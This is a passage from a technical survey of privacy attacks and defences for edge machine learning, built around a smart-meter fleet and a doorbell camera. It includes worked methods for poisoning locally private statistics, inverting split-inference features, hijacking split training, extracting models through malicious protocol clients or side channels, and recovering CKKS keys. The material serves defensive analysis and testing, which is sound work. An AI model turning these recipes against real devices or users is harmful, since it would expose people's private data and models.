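The correction can also be applied one report at a time. Each "yes" adds p / (2p − 1) homes to the count, or 1.58 at ε = 1, and each "no" subtracts (1 − p) / (2p − 1), or 0.58. A home whose true answer is "yes" then counts as 0.731 × 1.58 − 0.269 × 0.58 = 1 on average.

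### Why stronger privacy magnifies a false report

A compromised meter can skip the noise and always send "yes". At ε = 1, it then counts as 1.58 homes in the utility's estimate, and at ε = 0.1 it counts as 10.5. The count rises because honest meters report the truth only 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1. To recover the true share, the utility has to subtract the 47.5% of "yes" reports that noise alone would produce and multiply the small remainder by 20.

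If 50 meters do this, and 10% of the other 4,950 homes have a true "yes", the estimates are

ε = 1: (495 + 50 × 1.58) / 5,000 = 11.5%

ε = 0.1: (495 + 50 × 10.5) / 5,000 = 20.4%

Ordinary noise would partly hide this false shift. In a survey of 5,000 homes, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points at ε = 1 and 14 points at ε = 0.1, so a single survey at ε = 0.1 would be useless even without an attacker. However, the noise shrinks as the number of meters grows, while the false shift depends only on the share that are compromised. With 500,000 meters and ε = 0.1, the standard deviation would be 1.4 points, and 1% of the meters could still add 10 points.

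### A limit for every one-message protocol

A cleverer protocol cannot remove this weakness. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that if m of n devices are compromised, every locally private protocol in which each device sends a single message has a worst-case error of at least the order of

(1/ε) · (1/√n + m/n)

The proof relies on an earlier result that any ε-private way to report one bit is equivalent to randomised response followed by further processing, so an attack on randomised response also works on all the others. In the attack, randomly chosen devices always send the same answer, and the reports look like honest ones from a population with a higher share of "yes". The theorem gives only the order of magnitude of the error, and its exact form guarantees only that an error of that size occurs with a probability of at least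 1 in 78.

With d possible answers, m attackers among n devices can shift the whole distribution by about m√d / (εn), apart from a logarithmic factor. If they only lie about their true answers and then add the correct noise, they shift it by m/n. For 48 possible answers and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, about 1.4% of the devices could make the result meaningless. Some popular protocols allow a shift √d times larger than the limit requires. Cheu and colleagues also show that the 1/ε factor applies to averages of gradients, so training a model on locally noised updates has the same weakness.

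### Promoting chosen answers

An attacker may want to promote one answer instead of spoiling the whole result. Suppose the utility asks in which half hour of the day each home uses the most electricity. In the simplest extension of randomised response, at ε = 1, a meter reports the true half hour with probability 5.5% and each of the other 47 with probability 2%. A false report for six o'clock adds 28 homes to the estimate for that half hour, and 50 compromised meters raise its estimated share by 28 percentage points.

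Optimised unary encoding is a better choice here. The meter sends a list of 48 bits, one for each half hour. The bit for the true answer is 1 with probability 0.5, and each of the others is 1 with probability 0.27. A false 1 counts as only 3.2 homes, so the same attack adds about 3 points, close to the ordinary noise of 2.7 points.

The formulas behind these figures come from *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019). In the paper's strongest attack on unary encoding, each fake user sets the bits for all target answers to 1, then adds random 1s elsewhere until the total number of 1s looks normal. The paper tested it at ε = 1 on census data covering 102 US cities and 389,894 people, with 5% fake users and ten target cities. The targets' combined share rose by 158 percentage points under unary encoding and by 272 under the simpler method.

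They also attacked a protocol that finds "heavy hitters", the most common items in a long list. A manufacturer might use it to find its devices' most frequent fault codes. The protocol writes each item as a string of bits. Successive groups of users report on longer and longer beginnings of the string, and the protocol keeps only the most common ones. With 5% fake users, the attack put ten arbitrary items into the top 15 on all three datasets. Fake users who claimed a target item but added the correct noise failed to promote any target items, even when they made up 10% of all users.

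### Numerical readings and time series

False reports can also distort averages of sensor readings, particularly when the permitted range is wide. Suppose half-hourly readings average 0.15 kWh and the utility allows values from 0 to 5 kWh. A simple private method rounds each reading to 5 with probability reading / 5 and to 0 otherwise, then applies randomised response to the result. At ε = 1, a false report of the top value counts as 1.58 × 5 = 7.9 kWh, so 50 compromised meters raise the average to 0.23 kWh. The noise in one half hour's average is about 0.07 kWh. Averaging over a day would reduce the noise to 0.01 kWh but would not reduce the 0.08 kWh error from the false reports.

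An attacker can also change the noise rule. *PoisonCatcher* (Shuai, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes this attack on industrial sensors, where tampered firmware might alter ε or make the noise lopsided. In the yes-or-no survey at ε = 1, an unaltered meter in a home whose true answer is "no" reports "yes" 26.9% of the time. If a firmware update raised that rate to 30% on every meter, the estimate would rise from 10% to about 16%, and no single report would look wrong. *PEEL* (2025), which proposes an encoding meant to expose poisoning, warns that such changes can pass an audit because they can leave the recorded privacy budget unchanged.

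Later attacks target more complicated statistics. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (2025) presents the first attack on range queries, which count, for example, the homes that use between 10 and 15 kWh a day. Protocols for these queries process the reports heavily to improve accuracy, so the attacker must choose fake reports whose effect remains after processing. An adaptive version of the attack also evaded the defence in the study. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (2025) extends poisoning to records of people's movements.

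### Checking reports after they arrive

Shares cannot be negative or add up to more than 100%, so the collector can rescale impossible results. In the census test, rescaling reduced the effect of the attack on unary encoding from 158 points to 46. It would not help the yes-or-no survey, because 11.5% is a possible result.

The collector can also look for groups of fake users. Thousands of lists with 1s in the same ten places are unlikely to occur by chance, and removing such lists reduced the gain in the census test to almost zero. But the check failed when Cao and colleagues had each fake user support only a random subset of the targets. It also missed attacks with one or two targets, or with no more than 0.1% fake users.

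For attacks with a single target, the researchers compared how often pairs of answers appear together to find the suspicious answer, then set its share to one minus the combined share of the other answers. They report that this reduced the attack's gain from 2.37 to 0.095 with 10% fake users. The 2.37 figure is doubtful because their own formula gives about 0.3 for one target.

Another check limits how many identical reports can count. Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, applied it to Hadamard response, a protocol in which each device sends one code from a large set. With a million devices, 4,095 possible answers and 10% of the devices compromised, the attack raised the total error to about 125 times its level without an attack. Capping the count of each code reduced this to about 1.15 times. With three possible answers,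 the cap had no effect. The attackers all sent the same code, which is the easiest pattern to cap, and the proven limit for other attacks is weaker.

For sensor data, Shuai and colleagues check whether each statistic stays within its historical range, whether related measurements still move together and whether any deviations are stable over time. A classifier then identifies the poisoned sources. Its F2 scores, which give more weight to finding poisoned data than to avoiding false alarms, were above 90.7%. The evidence for a meter fleet is weak because the test used daily weather data from 56 countries, not data from industrial sensors. The method also needs clean historical data and labelled examples of poisoning. When less than a quarter of the inputs were false, the historical check alone scored below 0.25. If each of the 288 daily reports had its own ε of 1, as the settings suggest,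 the privacy guarantee for a whole series was very weak.

### Making the device prove its noise

Instead of searching for odd reports, the collector can require proof that the device followed the protocol. The proof needs randomness from both sides. A simplified version for the yes-or-no question at ε = 1 works as follows:

1. The meter picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 61, and sends a commitment to this number and its answer.
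2. The utility sends its own random number, say 25.
3. The meter adds the two modulo 100 and gets 86. It reports its committed answer if the sum is below 73 and the opposite answer otherwise, so here it reports the opposite.
4. The meter attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the report correctly from the committed values.

The utility never learns the 61, so it cannot tell whether the meter reversed its answer. The meter must commit to its number before receiving the 25, because otherwise it could try different numbers until one produced the desired report.

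Sun and colleagues built proofs of this kind for Hadamard response and PI-RAPPOR, a compact method related to unary encoding. Creating the proofs took 0.10 to 0.25 seconds on server hardware, so a meter would need much longer. The messages total about 1 kB, which would take 8 to 10 seconds to send over a one-kilobit-per-second link.

A compromised meter can still calculate its report and withhold it if the result is unfavourable. The table gives the expected estimates for the fleet if the utility divides by the number of reports it receives:

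| What the 50 compromised meters do | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always send "yes" | 11.5% | 20.4% |
| Claim "yes", add correct noise, withhold any "no" report | 11.1% | 15.5% |
| Use the true answer, add correct noise, withhold any "no" report | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| Claim "yes", add correct noise, send every report | 10.9% | 10.9% |

The proof rules out only the first row, so for a yes-or-no question it removes at most about half of the false shift. It helps far more when a question has many possible answers. In the test with 4,095 possible answers, withholding reports raised the total error by less than 30% in both protocols, compared with more than a hundredfold without proofs. This comparison treats the answers the devices committed to as true, so it leaves out any error from false answers.

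Verity, a protocol that Bell-Clark and colleagues published in 2025, prevents selective withholding by having the device calculate its report under encryption, without seeing the result. According to Sun and colleagues, one yes-or-no report takes the device about 24 minutes and the server about 25, which is impractical for a large number of devices.

### False readings with correct noise

If a compromised meter substitutes a false "yes" for its real answer and then follows the protocol, its reports have the same distribution as those from a home where the answer really is "yes". No statistical test of the reports alone can tell the two apart, although comparison with past data or other sensors may raise suspicion. A proof that the meter correctly added noise to a committed answer doesn't help either, because the answer itself may be false.

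Checking the input requires evidence from outside the reporting program. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024) describes a scheme in which a trusted component signs each raw reading together with its time. A separate app adds the noise and proves that it used a validly signed reading from the right period, without revealing the reading. The meter therefore only has to sign readings, while a phone or home hub can add the noise and produce the proof.

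They tested three versions on data from 5,567 households with smart meters. Creating a proof took 0.6 to 1.8 seconds on a desktop computer, and each report with its proof was 200 to 360 bytes. The app also needs a file of 16 to 53 MB to create proofs. This file would best be installed in advance, because even the smallest one would take a day and a half to download over the one-kilobit link.

Signing the input stops a dishonest app from lying about it, but does not stop an attacker who controls the signing component or tampers with what the sensor measures. The app can also still withhold its report, because it sees the report before sending it. If the attacker withholds unfavourable reports at ε = 0.1, signing the input reduces the estimate only from 15.5% to 15.0%.

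Limiting enrolment reduces the number of fake devices but not the number of real ones that an attacker has taken over. Cao and colleagues cite prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account, so open registration offers little protection. They also consider requiring each participant to solve a computing puzzle, but this would burden small devices more than an attacker with a powerful computer. A utility can do better by accepting only keys that match installed meters.

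### Reducing the need for noise on each device

Cheu and colleagues recommend shuffling or secure multi-party computation if manipulation is a concern. A shuffler removes the senders' names and mixes the reports, so each device can add less noise for the same overall privacy. If this allowed the meters to use a local ε of 3 instead of 1, a false "yes" would count as 1.05 homes instead of 1.58. However, shuffling makes a bad report harder to trace, although one of Bontekoe and colleagues' versions lets the server check each proof without learning who sent it. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang et al., 2026) divides the users into groups with separate shufflers, but it needs a public upper limit on the number of corrupted users. A utility could easily set this limit too low if many meters share a flaw.

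With secure summation, each meter submits an exact 0 or 1, and the system adds noise only to the total. Each meter must prove that it submitted a 0 or a 1, since otherwise it could submit 500. With this proof, a false "yes" counts as one home at any ε, and 50 false reports raise the estimate to 10.9%. The total also needs much less noise, as under central differential privacy.

For numerical readings, the permitted range still affects how much false reports can shift the average. If 50 meters falsely submit the maximum of 5 kWh, the average rises from 0.15 to 0.20 kWh. Lowering the maximum to 1 kWh would limit the increase to about 0.01 kWh, but the average would understate demand from homes that charge cars.

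## Checking inference that is split with the cloud or run on encrypted data

Local differential privacy adds noise that averages out over 5,000 homes but not in a single answer, so it is of little use to a doorbell camera that uses a cloud model to identify visitors from one picture. The camera can instead use split inference, which sends the cloud only intermediate values, or it can encrypt the picture and let the cloud calculate on the encrypted data. Split inference is much faster, but it may reveal the picture. Encryption hides the picture, though attackers can still learn from the answers.

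### Turning features back into pictures

Engineers call the intermediate values features. Suppose f stands for the device's layers and h for the features that the cloud received. An attacker who knows f can search for a picture x that minimises

d(f(x), h) + λ · R(x)

where d is a distance and R is a penalty for implausible pictures. This is gradient matching with features in place of gradients. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, limit the search to pictures that an image generator can produce, so that it works at higher resolutions and on deeper networks than earlier attacks did.

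An attacker can also manage without knowing f:

1. Obtain a camera of the same model.
2. Show it many pictures and record the features it sends.
3. Train a decoder, a network that turns features into pictures, on these pairs.
4. Apply the decoder to the features from other people's cameras.

In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained such a decoder on 4,096 pairs. They split the classifier ResNet-50 at four depths, then checked whether a complete ResNet-50 labelled the recovered pictures correctly and whether a vision-language model identified the same main object in them as in the originals. The table also gives the number of values the device would send for a 224 × 224 picture, which has 150,528 values.

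| Split after | Values sent | Correct label | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of layers | 802,816 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Second group | 401,408 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Third group | 200,704 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Fourth group | 100,352 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

The leak shrinks substantially only at the last split, where the features have fewer values than the picture. Even the 36.8% figure overstates the harm there, because the cloud is meant to work out the label anyway, and a decoder that draws a generic dog from a dog's features reveals nothing more. But this split removes the reason for using the cloud, since the device has to run everything except ResNet-50's final layer and store about 23.5 million weights (94 MB).

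Transformers, a newer type of network, do not shrink their features in this way. A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 × 224 picture into 196 patches and describes each with 768 values. That makes 150,528 values at every depth, the same number as in the picture.

Sensor signals can be visible in a network's intermediate features without any decoder. *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, a 2020 study of heart recordings, plotted the features a small convolutional network produced after two layers. Some of the 16 channels closely resembled the original electrocardiogram.

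Newer decoders produce more convincing pictures, partly by inventing detail. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) first predict an average picture from the features and the uncertainty of each part. They then draw a random starting point from that range and refine it with an image generator that uses the features throughout. On five modern networks, a standard classifier gave the recovered picture the same label as the original in 79% to 81% of cases. Each random draw gives a different picture for the same features, so a tester can compare several draws. If a visitor's face changes between them, the decoder is inventing it. A face that stays the same may come from the features, but a generator can also add the same invented detail every time.

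### Defences that fail against a retrained decoder

A defence changes the features, so a decoder trained on unprotected features may fail even if the information is still there. But the attacker can usually buy a protected camera and train a new decoder on its features.

Three common defences are NoPeek, DISCO and adding noise to the features. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) explains that NoPeek trains the device's layers to reduce the correlation between input and features. DISCO removes some of the features. Ren and colleagues tested noise and NoPeek together at the shallowest split. The combination reduced the share of correct labels from 61.0% to 26.9% for an older search attack, but only from 71.3% to 62.2% for their decoder. With DISCO, the decoder still achieved 59.0%.

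Perera and colleagues trained every attack on the protected features. They measured how well a standard program could still find and outline objects in the recovered pictures:

| Features sent | Loss of accuracy for the camera's owner | Object score |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | None | 65.9% |
| DISCO | 2.0 points | 60.2% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.8 points | 37.7% |

Ordinary compression protected the pictures better than the purpose-built defence and reduced accuracy less. A camera may need compression anyway, because the features from ResNet-50's first group of layers take up 3.2 MB at four bytes per value, about 21 times as much as the uncompressed picture. However, at a score of 37.7%, many objects are still recognisable.

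Shuffling the patches of a vision transformer is another defence that is weaker than it looks. The cloud can still classify shuffled patches because each patch's values also encode its position, but an attacker can use the same information to undo the shuffling. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) found that shuffling cut the similarity score SSIM from 0.700 to 0.246 when an ordinary decoder reconstructed the images. They then trained a small network to predict each patch's position, put the patches back in order and ran the decoder again. The reconstructed images were about as good as without shuffling.

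Dropping some patches helped more, but mainly at late splits. In a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every depth.

The same problem affects language models, which matter for devices with voice assistants. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) tested a defence that adds a correction to the features, learned by training against a simulated attacker. That attacker recovered only about 50% of the words and word fragments in the prompt, but a new attacker trained from scratch on the same protected features recovered more than 85%.

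A short proof explains the failure. The device sends h + δ(h), where the correction δ(h) always varies less than h does. If two different feature lists h₁ and h₂ led to the same message, then

h₁ − h₂ = δ(h₂) − δ(h₁)

and the correction would have varied exactly as much as the features, which contradicts the assumption. Every message therefore corresponds to just one h. The correction disguises the information without removing any of it.

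### Defences that remove information

Noorbakhsh and colleagues instead compress the features into a much shorter list of values, between 256 and 1,024 per word, and do not add the original features back. Different inputs can then produce the same message. This reduced the recovery of sensitive words, such as diagnoses and names, by 15% to 35% and increased the delay by less than 9%, but many sensitive words remain recoverable.

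Leggio and colleagues removed the position codes from the device's part of the transformer and retrained its layers, one at a time, to give the same final answers. They also retrained every part of their attack on the new features. With shuffling, SSIM stayed below 0.4 for ViT-B/16. At a split after four blocks, it was 0.385 and the classifier was 80.9% accurate. Also training the device's layers to confuse a position predictor lowered SSIM to 0.280 and accuracy to 72.2%.

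A defence can also appear to work because it makes the features useless to everyone. One of the strategies in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (2025) often reduced both the attacker and the server to near-random guessing.

A tester should therefore start with an unprotected copy of the system and confirm that the decoder works. The tester should then switch on the defence, train a decoder from scratch on protected features, and compare the decoder's results with the cloud model's accuracy under the same settings. Testing only with a decoder built for one layout is not enough, because shuffling would have passed that test. The tester should also look for information beyond what the cloud's answer contains, such as a visitor's face when the cloud only needs to know that somebody is there.

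Splitting a model also does not reduce how much it memorizes from its training data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Membership Inference Attack Against Collaborative Inference in Industrial IoT*, studied this risk for factory devices that share a model with a server. Suppose a model was trained on vibration recordings of failing pumps. A competitor who has such a recording and finds that it was in the training data learns that the plant recorded that fault. Hiding the features of new recordings would not prevent this, but clipping and noise during training would limit it.

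### A server that steers split training

In split learning, the device and the server train their parts of the model together. The device sends features, and the server returns gradients, which the device uses to adjust its layers. A malicious server can use those gradients to make the device's features easy to decode.

Pasquini and Ateniese, two of the researchers behind the dead-model attack on secure aggregation, described this method with Bernaschi in 2021. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists it as the feature-space hijacking attack. The server proceeds as follows:

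1. It trains its own encoder and decoder on public pictures, so that the decoder can rebuild a picture from the encoder's output.
2. It trains a second network to distinguish its encoder's outputs from the device's features.
3. It ignores the agreed task and returns gradients that make the device's features harder to distinguish from the encoder's outputs.
4. Once the two look alike, it applies its decoder to the device's features.

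The device receives only lists of numbers and cannot easily detect which task they serve. Freezing the device's layers before private data passes through them prevents this kind of steering. The owner must still trust whoever trained those layers, because a dishonest supplier could have trained them to produce outputs that are easy to decode.

Tests of split training also have to cover everything that crosses the network. In some designs, the device sends the server gradients as well as features. According to *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, a 2026 re-examination of four training projects, a privacy claim for such a design is invalid if only the features were tested.

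Encrypting the features can protect them. *Split Ways* (2023) used homomorphic encryption to do this for heart recordings, and reduced the network to two convolutional layers and one linear layer to keep the computation manageable.

### What encrypted inference leaves exposed

Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation hide a device's reading and the intermediate values from the cloud, but they don't hide which device sent the request or when.

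Both methods can also keep the model's weights from the device, but the answers depend on those weights. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, point out that d + 1 answers are enough to copy a linear layer with d inputs if the answers are exact scores. Take a layer with two inputs:

| Input | Score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | The offset is 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | The first weight is 0.3 |
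| (0, 1) | 0.4 | The second weight is −0.1 |

The meter forecaster is harder to copy because its ReLUs switch on and off. But while none of them switches, it behaves like a linear layer with 48 inputs. An attacker can describe it exactly around any chosen day with 49 queries, then repeat this for other days to cover more of the network.

HE-OFT returns only the most likely label, so an attacker learns far less from each query. The labels still reveal where the model's prediction changes. An attacker can repeatedly halve the distance between an input labelled "visitor" and one labelled "parcel" to find the boundary to one part in a million with 20 queries. HE-OFT also limits the number of queries per client, although an attacker with 50 compromised devices could make 50 times as many.

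Membership inference also relies on the model's answers. Encryption does not change those answers, so protection has to come from adding noise during training or making the answers less detailed.

Encryption also prevents the provider from checking inputs for abuse. In plain data, the provider could easily spot a series of queries that differ in one reading at a time. Under encryption, it can count the queries but cannot see that they form a pattern, or that an input lies far outside the range of any real sensor. It could require a zero-knowledge proof that each input is in range, with overhead similar to that of the proofs for model updates, but these proofs would not reveal the pattern.

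### Clients that break the protocol

Many protocols for encrypted inference have security proofs that assume honest-but-curious parties. A company can perhaps promise that its own servers will follow the protocol, but not that thousands of devices in other people's homes will.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed in 2021, in work on a protocol called Muse, how a dishonest client can exploit the assumption. In the protocols they attacked, the client and server hold shares of every intermediate value and combine them at each ReLU. Suppose a value is −3, which is 997 modulo 1,000. The client holds 250 and the server holds 747. An honest client enters 250, and the ReLU turns −3 into 0. A dishonest client enters 260 instead:

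260 + 747 = 1,007, which is 7 modulo 1,000

The ReLU now lets the 7 through. By adding or subtracting suitable amounts, the client can keep any ReLU open or closed. This lets it turn the network into a series of linear calculations and solve for the weights layer by layer, using far fewer queries than an attacker who sees only the answers would need.

Muse prevents this by attaching a secret tag to each share, so that an altered share fails a check. SIMC, a 2022 protocol, gives the same kind of protection with less overhead. Neither stops a client from following the protocol and using the model's answers to copy it.

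A provider can test for this weakness with a modified client that changes one share by a known amount. The protocol should stop. If it returns a different answer, the model is at risk.

### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

CKKS is a homomorphic encryption scheme widely used for machine learning because it can calculate with fractions. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues, 2025) explains that CKKS allows small errors in exchange for speed. Those errors can become a security problem when someone shares a decrypted result.

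In a much simplified version, the secret key s is 37 and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. To encrypt the value 500, the device picks a random number a, say 13, and a small error, say 3. It sends a together with

b = 500 + 3 − 13 × 37 = 22

Whoever has the key decrypts this by adding 13 × 37 = 481 to 22, which gives 503, close enough to 500 for an approximate scheme.

Suppose a meter decrypts its forecast and reports the 503 to the utility, which already has a and b. The utility calculates 503 − 22 = 481 and solves 13 × s = 481 modulo 1,000. The only solution is the key, 37, which lets the utility decrypt everything else the meter has encrypted with it. Exact schemes round the error away before they output the result, so the utility would see 500, calculate 478 and get the wrong key.

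Real keys are lists of thousands of numbers, but the same subtraction works on them. The standard remedy is to add enough fresh random noise to a decrypted result before sharing it to hide the original error. If the meter reports 524, the utility gets 502 and a wrong key. The added noise makes the result less precise, so the designer has to plan for it when choosing the scheme's settings. A device that never shares its decrypted results does not need the added noise. A tester should also check logs and error reports, since these may contain exact results.

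### Devices that share one key

In encrypted federated learning, a server can normally add up updates only if they are all encrypted with the same key, so many systems give every device the same secret key. A device that intercepts another's update can then decrypt it.

Costa, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, address this in a design for small devices. A hybrid scheme saves the device most of the work:

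1. The device encrypts its update with a light cipher, PASTA, under a key of its own.
2. It encrypts that short key with the homomorphic scheme and sends both to the server.
3. The server decrypts the light cipher while everything stays inside the homomorphic encryption. It now has a homomorphic encryption of the update.
4. The server adds up the updates, and the devices decrypt the total.

In earlier versions, an eavesdropping device could use the shared homomorphic key to decrypt the light key from step 2 and then read the update. Costa and colleagues propose two fixes. In one, each device adds a secret mask to its light key before encrypting it. The server knows the mask and subtracts it without decrypting the key. In the other, the device wraps the encrypted key in a second layer of ordinary encryption that only the server can remove.

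Every device still holds the same homomorphic key, so both fixes fail if the server colludes with a single device. In a fleet of 5,000 meters, a utility could get the key by opening one meter on its own test bench. Costa and colleagues assume that the server does not collude with any device.

Threshold encryption replaces the shared key with one divided among several holders. In the CKKS example, one holder could have 12 and another 25, which add up to the key, 37. To decrypt, the first calculates 13 × 12 = 156 and the second 13 × 25 = 325. Adding both results to 22 gives 503 without anyone reconstructing the key. Each holder must add noise to its result, because otherwise anyone could divide 156 by 13 and learn the first holder's share.

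HE-OFT uses this kind of encryption. The scheme lets the designer choose how many holders must cooperate, but Kanpak and colleagues' implementation requires all of them, so one absent holder would block every answer. A committee of mains-powered meters with a lower threshold would suit the fleet better.

The holders also need to know what they are decrypting. Kanpak and colleagues prove that their system requires an honest server, because a dishonest one could submit part of the hidden model for decryption and the holders could not tell. Likewise, a utility could submit one home's update instead of the fleet's total. If the utility had to publish all the encrypted updates, the holders could add them up and refuse to decrypt any ciphertext that did not match.

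Multi-key encryption lets each device create its own key. The server can still combine the ciphertexts, but decrypting the result requires all the keys involved. The ciphertexts usually grow with the number of keys, so these schemes are a poor fit for thousands of meters. Costa and colleagues leave a lightweight version to future work.

### What an answer costs

The table compares three of the options. The systems do different jobs, so the figures give orders of magnitude, not a ranking. The memory figures are the minimum needed to hold the largest item the device has to store.

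| | Split inference with ResNet-50, last split | Threshold CKKS in HE-OFT | Light cipher with homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | One picture | One label | One update of about 8,000 weights |
| Device memory | 94 MB | About 340 MB for the vision model | 1.8 MB |
| Encrypted computation | None | 443 to 1,713 s on one processor core, 56 to 255 s with a graphics processor | 0.34 s for the device, 1,400 s for the server |
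| Traffic | 0.4 MB | 13.5 MiB, or up to 1.6 GiB without a server-side refresh | 1.8 MB |

HE-OFT needs minutes even though it encrypts very little of the calculation. The device runs the large public part of the model on its own unencrypted data, and the server only applies the last layer and picks the highest score. Even 56 seconds is too long when a visitor is at the door. Transferring the data for one answer over the one-kilobit radio link would take more than 31 hours.

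The hybrid scheme moves the work to the server. At the same rate per weight, converting one meter's update would take about 30 minutes, and a round with all 5,000 meters about 105 days of machine time. Many machines could share the work, but secure aggregation computes the same sum with far less computation. The device times are also optimistic, because Costa and colleagues measured them on a cloud computer.

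The homomorphically encrypted key accounts for all but about 50 kB of the hybrid scheme's 1.8 MB upload. If the factory registered that key with the server in advance, the meter would send only updates encrypted with the light cipher. A transmission would then take about seven minutes over the slow link instead of four hours, and the meter would not need memory for the large ciphertext.

Another way to save effort is to encrypt only the most revealing parts of an update, an approach Huang and colleagues analyse for larger models. It makes little sense for the meter forecaster, because a typical CKKS ciphertext holds 8,192 values. The entire update fits into two ciphertexts, and partial encryption could save at most one. It would also be easy to choose the wrong parts to encrypt. If the meter encrypted the offset gradients but left the weight gradients readable, an observer could still tell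 from a pair such as 0.15 and 0.6 that one reading was four times the other.

Secure multi-party computation is practical for some large jobs that don't need immediate results. *On Privacy-Preserved Machine Learning Using Secure Multi-Party Computing* (Mudannayake, Indika and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of more than two million patients from Chicago hospitals that ran in just over seven minutes across a wide-area network. The paper lists fast protocols for small devices among the open problems.

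For the meter forecaster, running the whole model on the meter is simpler than any of these options. The model takes up 42 kB and needs about 10,000 multiplications per forecast, so a meter that can train it can also run it. No readings or features then leave the home when the meter makes a forecast. However, every meter contains a complete copy of the model, which anyone who opens the meter can try to extract.

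## Protecting models on devices and data in trusted hardware

A meter's model can leak even if its software is locked, because the chip gives off physical signals that depend on the numbers it handles. Trusted hardware on a server has a related weakness, because the server's operator can watch how the protected program uses the rest of the machine, even without being able to read the protected data.

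### What a thief gains from one device

A thief with a model's weights can run it without limit and calculate exact losses and gradients, while an outsider who queries the model gets one answer at a time and the provider can limit the queries. This access makes membership inference easier, as Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) point out in *No TPU Left Behind*. It also helps with evasion attacks, because gradients show which small changes to an input alter the output most. If all 5,000 meters run the same weights, an input that fools the stolen copy also fools every meter.

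Recovering even part of a model helps an attacker. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) kept the layers that an attacker could recover from an image classifier and retrained the rest. The more layers they kept, the less training data they needed to match the original's accuracy, and the more often inputs crafted against the copy also fooled the original.

The fleet's privacy should not depend on keeping the weights secret, since federated learning sends them to every meter. Differentially private training is a better safeguard because it limits membership inference by anyone who sees the model, including a thief with all 10,416 weights.

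### Why a chip gives its numbers away

A processor stores numbers as bits and uses a little power whenever a bit changes. To calculate one output of a layer, it multiplies each input x by its weight w and adds the product to a running total:

new total = old total + w · x

Researchers usually assume that the power draw at this moment rises with the number of bits that flip or with the number of ones in the result. Suppose the old total is 5 (0101 in binary) and the input is 1. A weight of 1 changes the total to 6 (0110), which flips two bits, while a weight of 5 changes it to 10 (1010), which flips all four. A single measurement is usually too noisy to tell these weights apart, but over many known inputs, predictions based on the correct weight match the measured power draw better than predictions based on wrong ones. Correlation power analysis, which researchers first developed to attack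 encryption, uses this comparison.

The product depends on both the input and the weight, so an attacker who knows the weights can try to work out the inputs. The changing currents also produce electromagnetic fields, which a probe near the chip can pick up. Timing reveals information if the program takes different paths for different values, for instance by skipping multiplications by zero. Memory traffic reveals information if a value determines which address the program reads. *Leaky Nets* (2021) describes attacks that used power and timing to recover both models and inputs from microcontrollers, the small processors found in devices such as meters.

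### Experiments on small devices

In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of a microcontroller running a network with 67 weights. They recovered all 32 bits of one first-layer weight in 99% of trials with 171 measurements. The attacker had to choose the inputs and first practise on a programmable device of the same type, which took 50,000 measurements. The researchers practised on the same board they attacked, so they did not test the effect of differences between chips. They also chose the easiest target, the network's first multiplication. The meter network has 3,072 weights in its first layer alone, and the attacker cannot know the inputs to later layers until they have recovered the weights in earlier ones.

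Larger devices do many calculations at once, which blurs the signal. With their *BarraCUDA* attack, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered network parameters from Nvidia's Jetson boards, which run image recognition in cameras and robots. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), this took about 15 million measurements over ten days, with a probe close to the chip, chosen inputs and knowledge of the model's structure. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended such attacks to the specialised matrix units of a newer Jetson board, using a two-layer network. They also detected emissions from a desktop graphics card one metre away through glass, in a proof of concept that did not recover a full model.

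Google's Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks, also leaks information about the models on it. AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* reports that an attack recreated a model on this chip with 99.91% accuracy. But the underlying paper, *TPUXtract*, describes recovering only the type and settings of each layer, so a thief would still need the trained weights.

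Inputs and answers can be more sensitive than the model. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used an Edge TPU's electromagnetic emissions to reconstruct the images it was processing. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe to a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, while it ran a language model. With 97.2% accuracy, they identified which of 50 health and privacy keywords the model was generating. For words the attack had not been trained on, the correct word had a median rank of 54 in a vocabulary of about 128,000. The attack is passive and does not alter the victim's software, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. The processor ran at a fixed speed, the replies in the main test all had the same two-word form, and a hardware signal marked the moment to measure.

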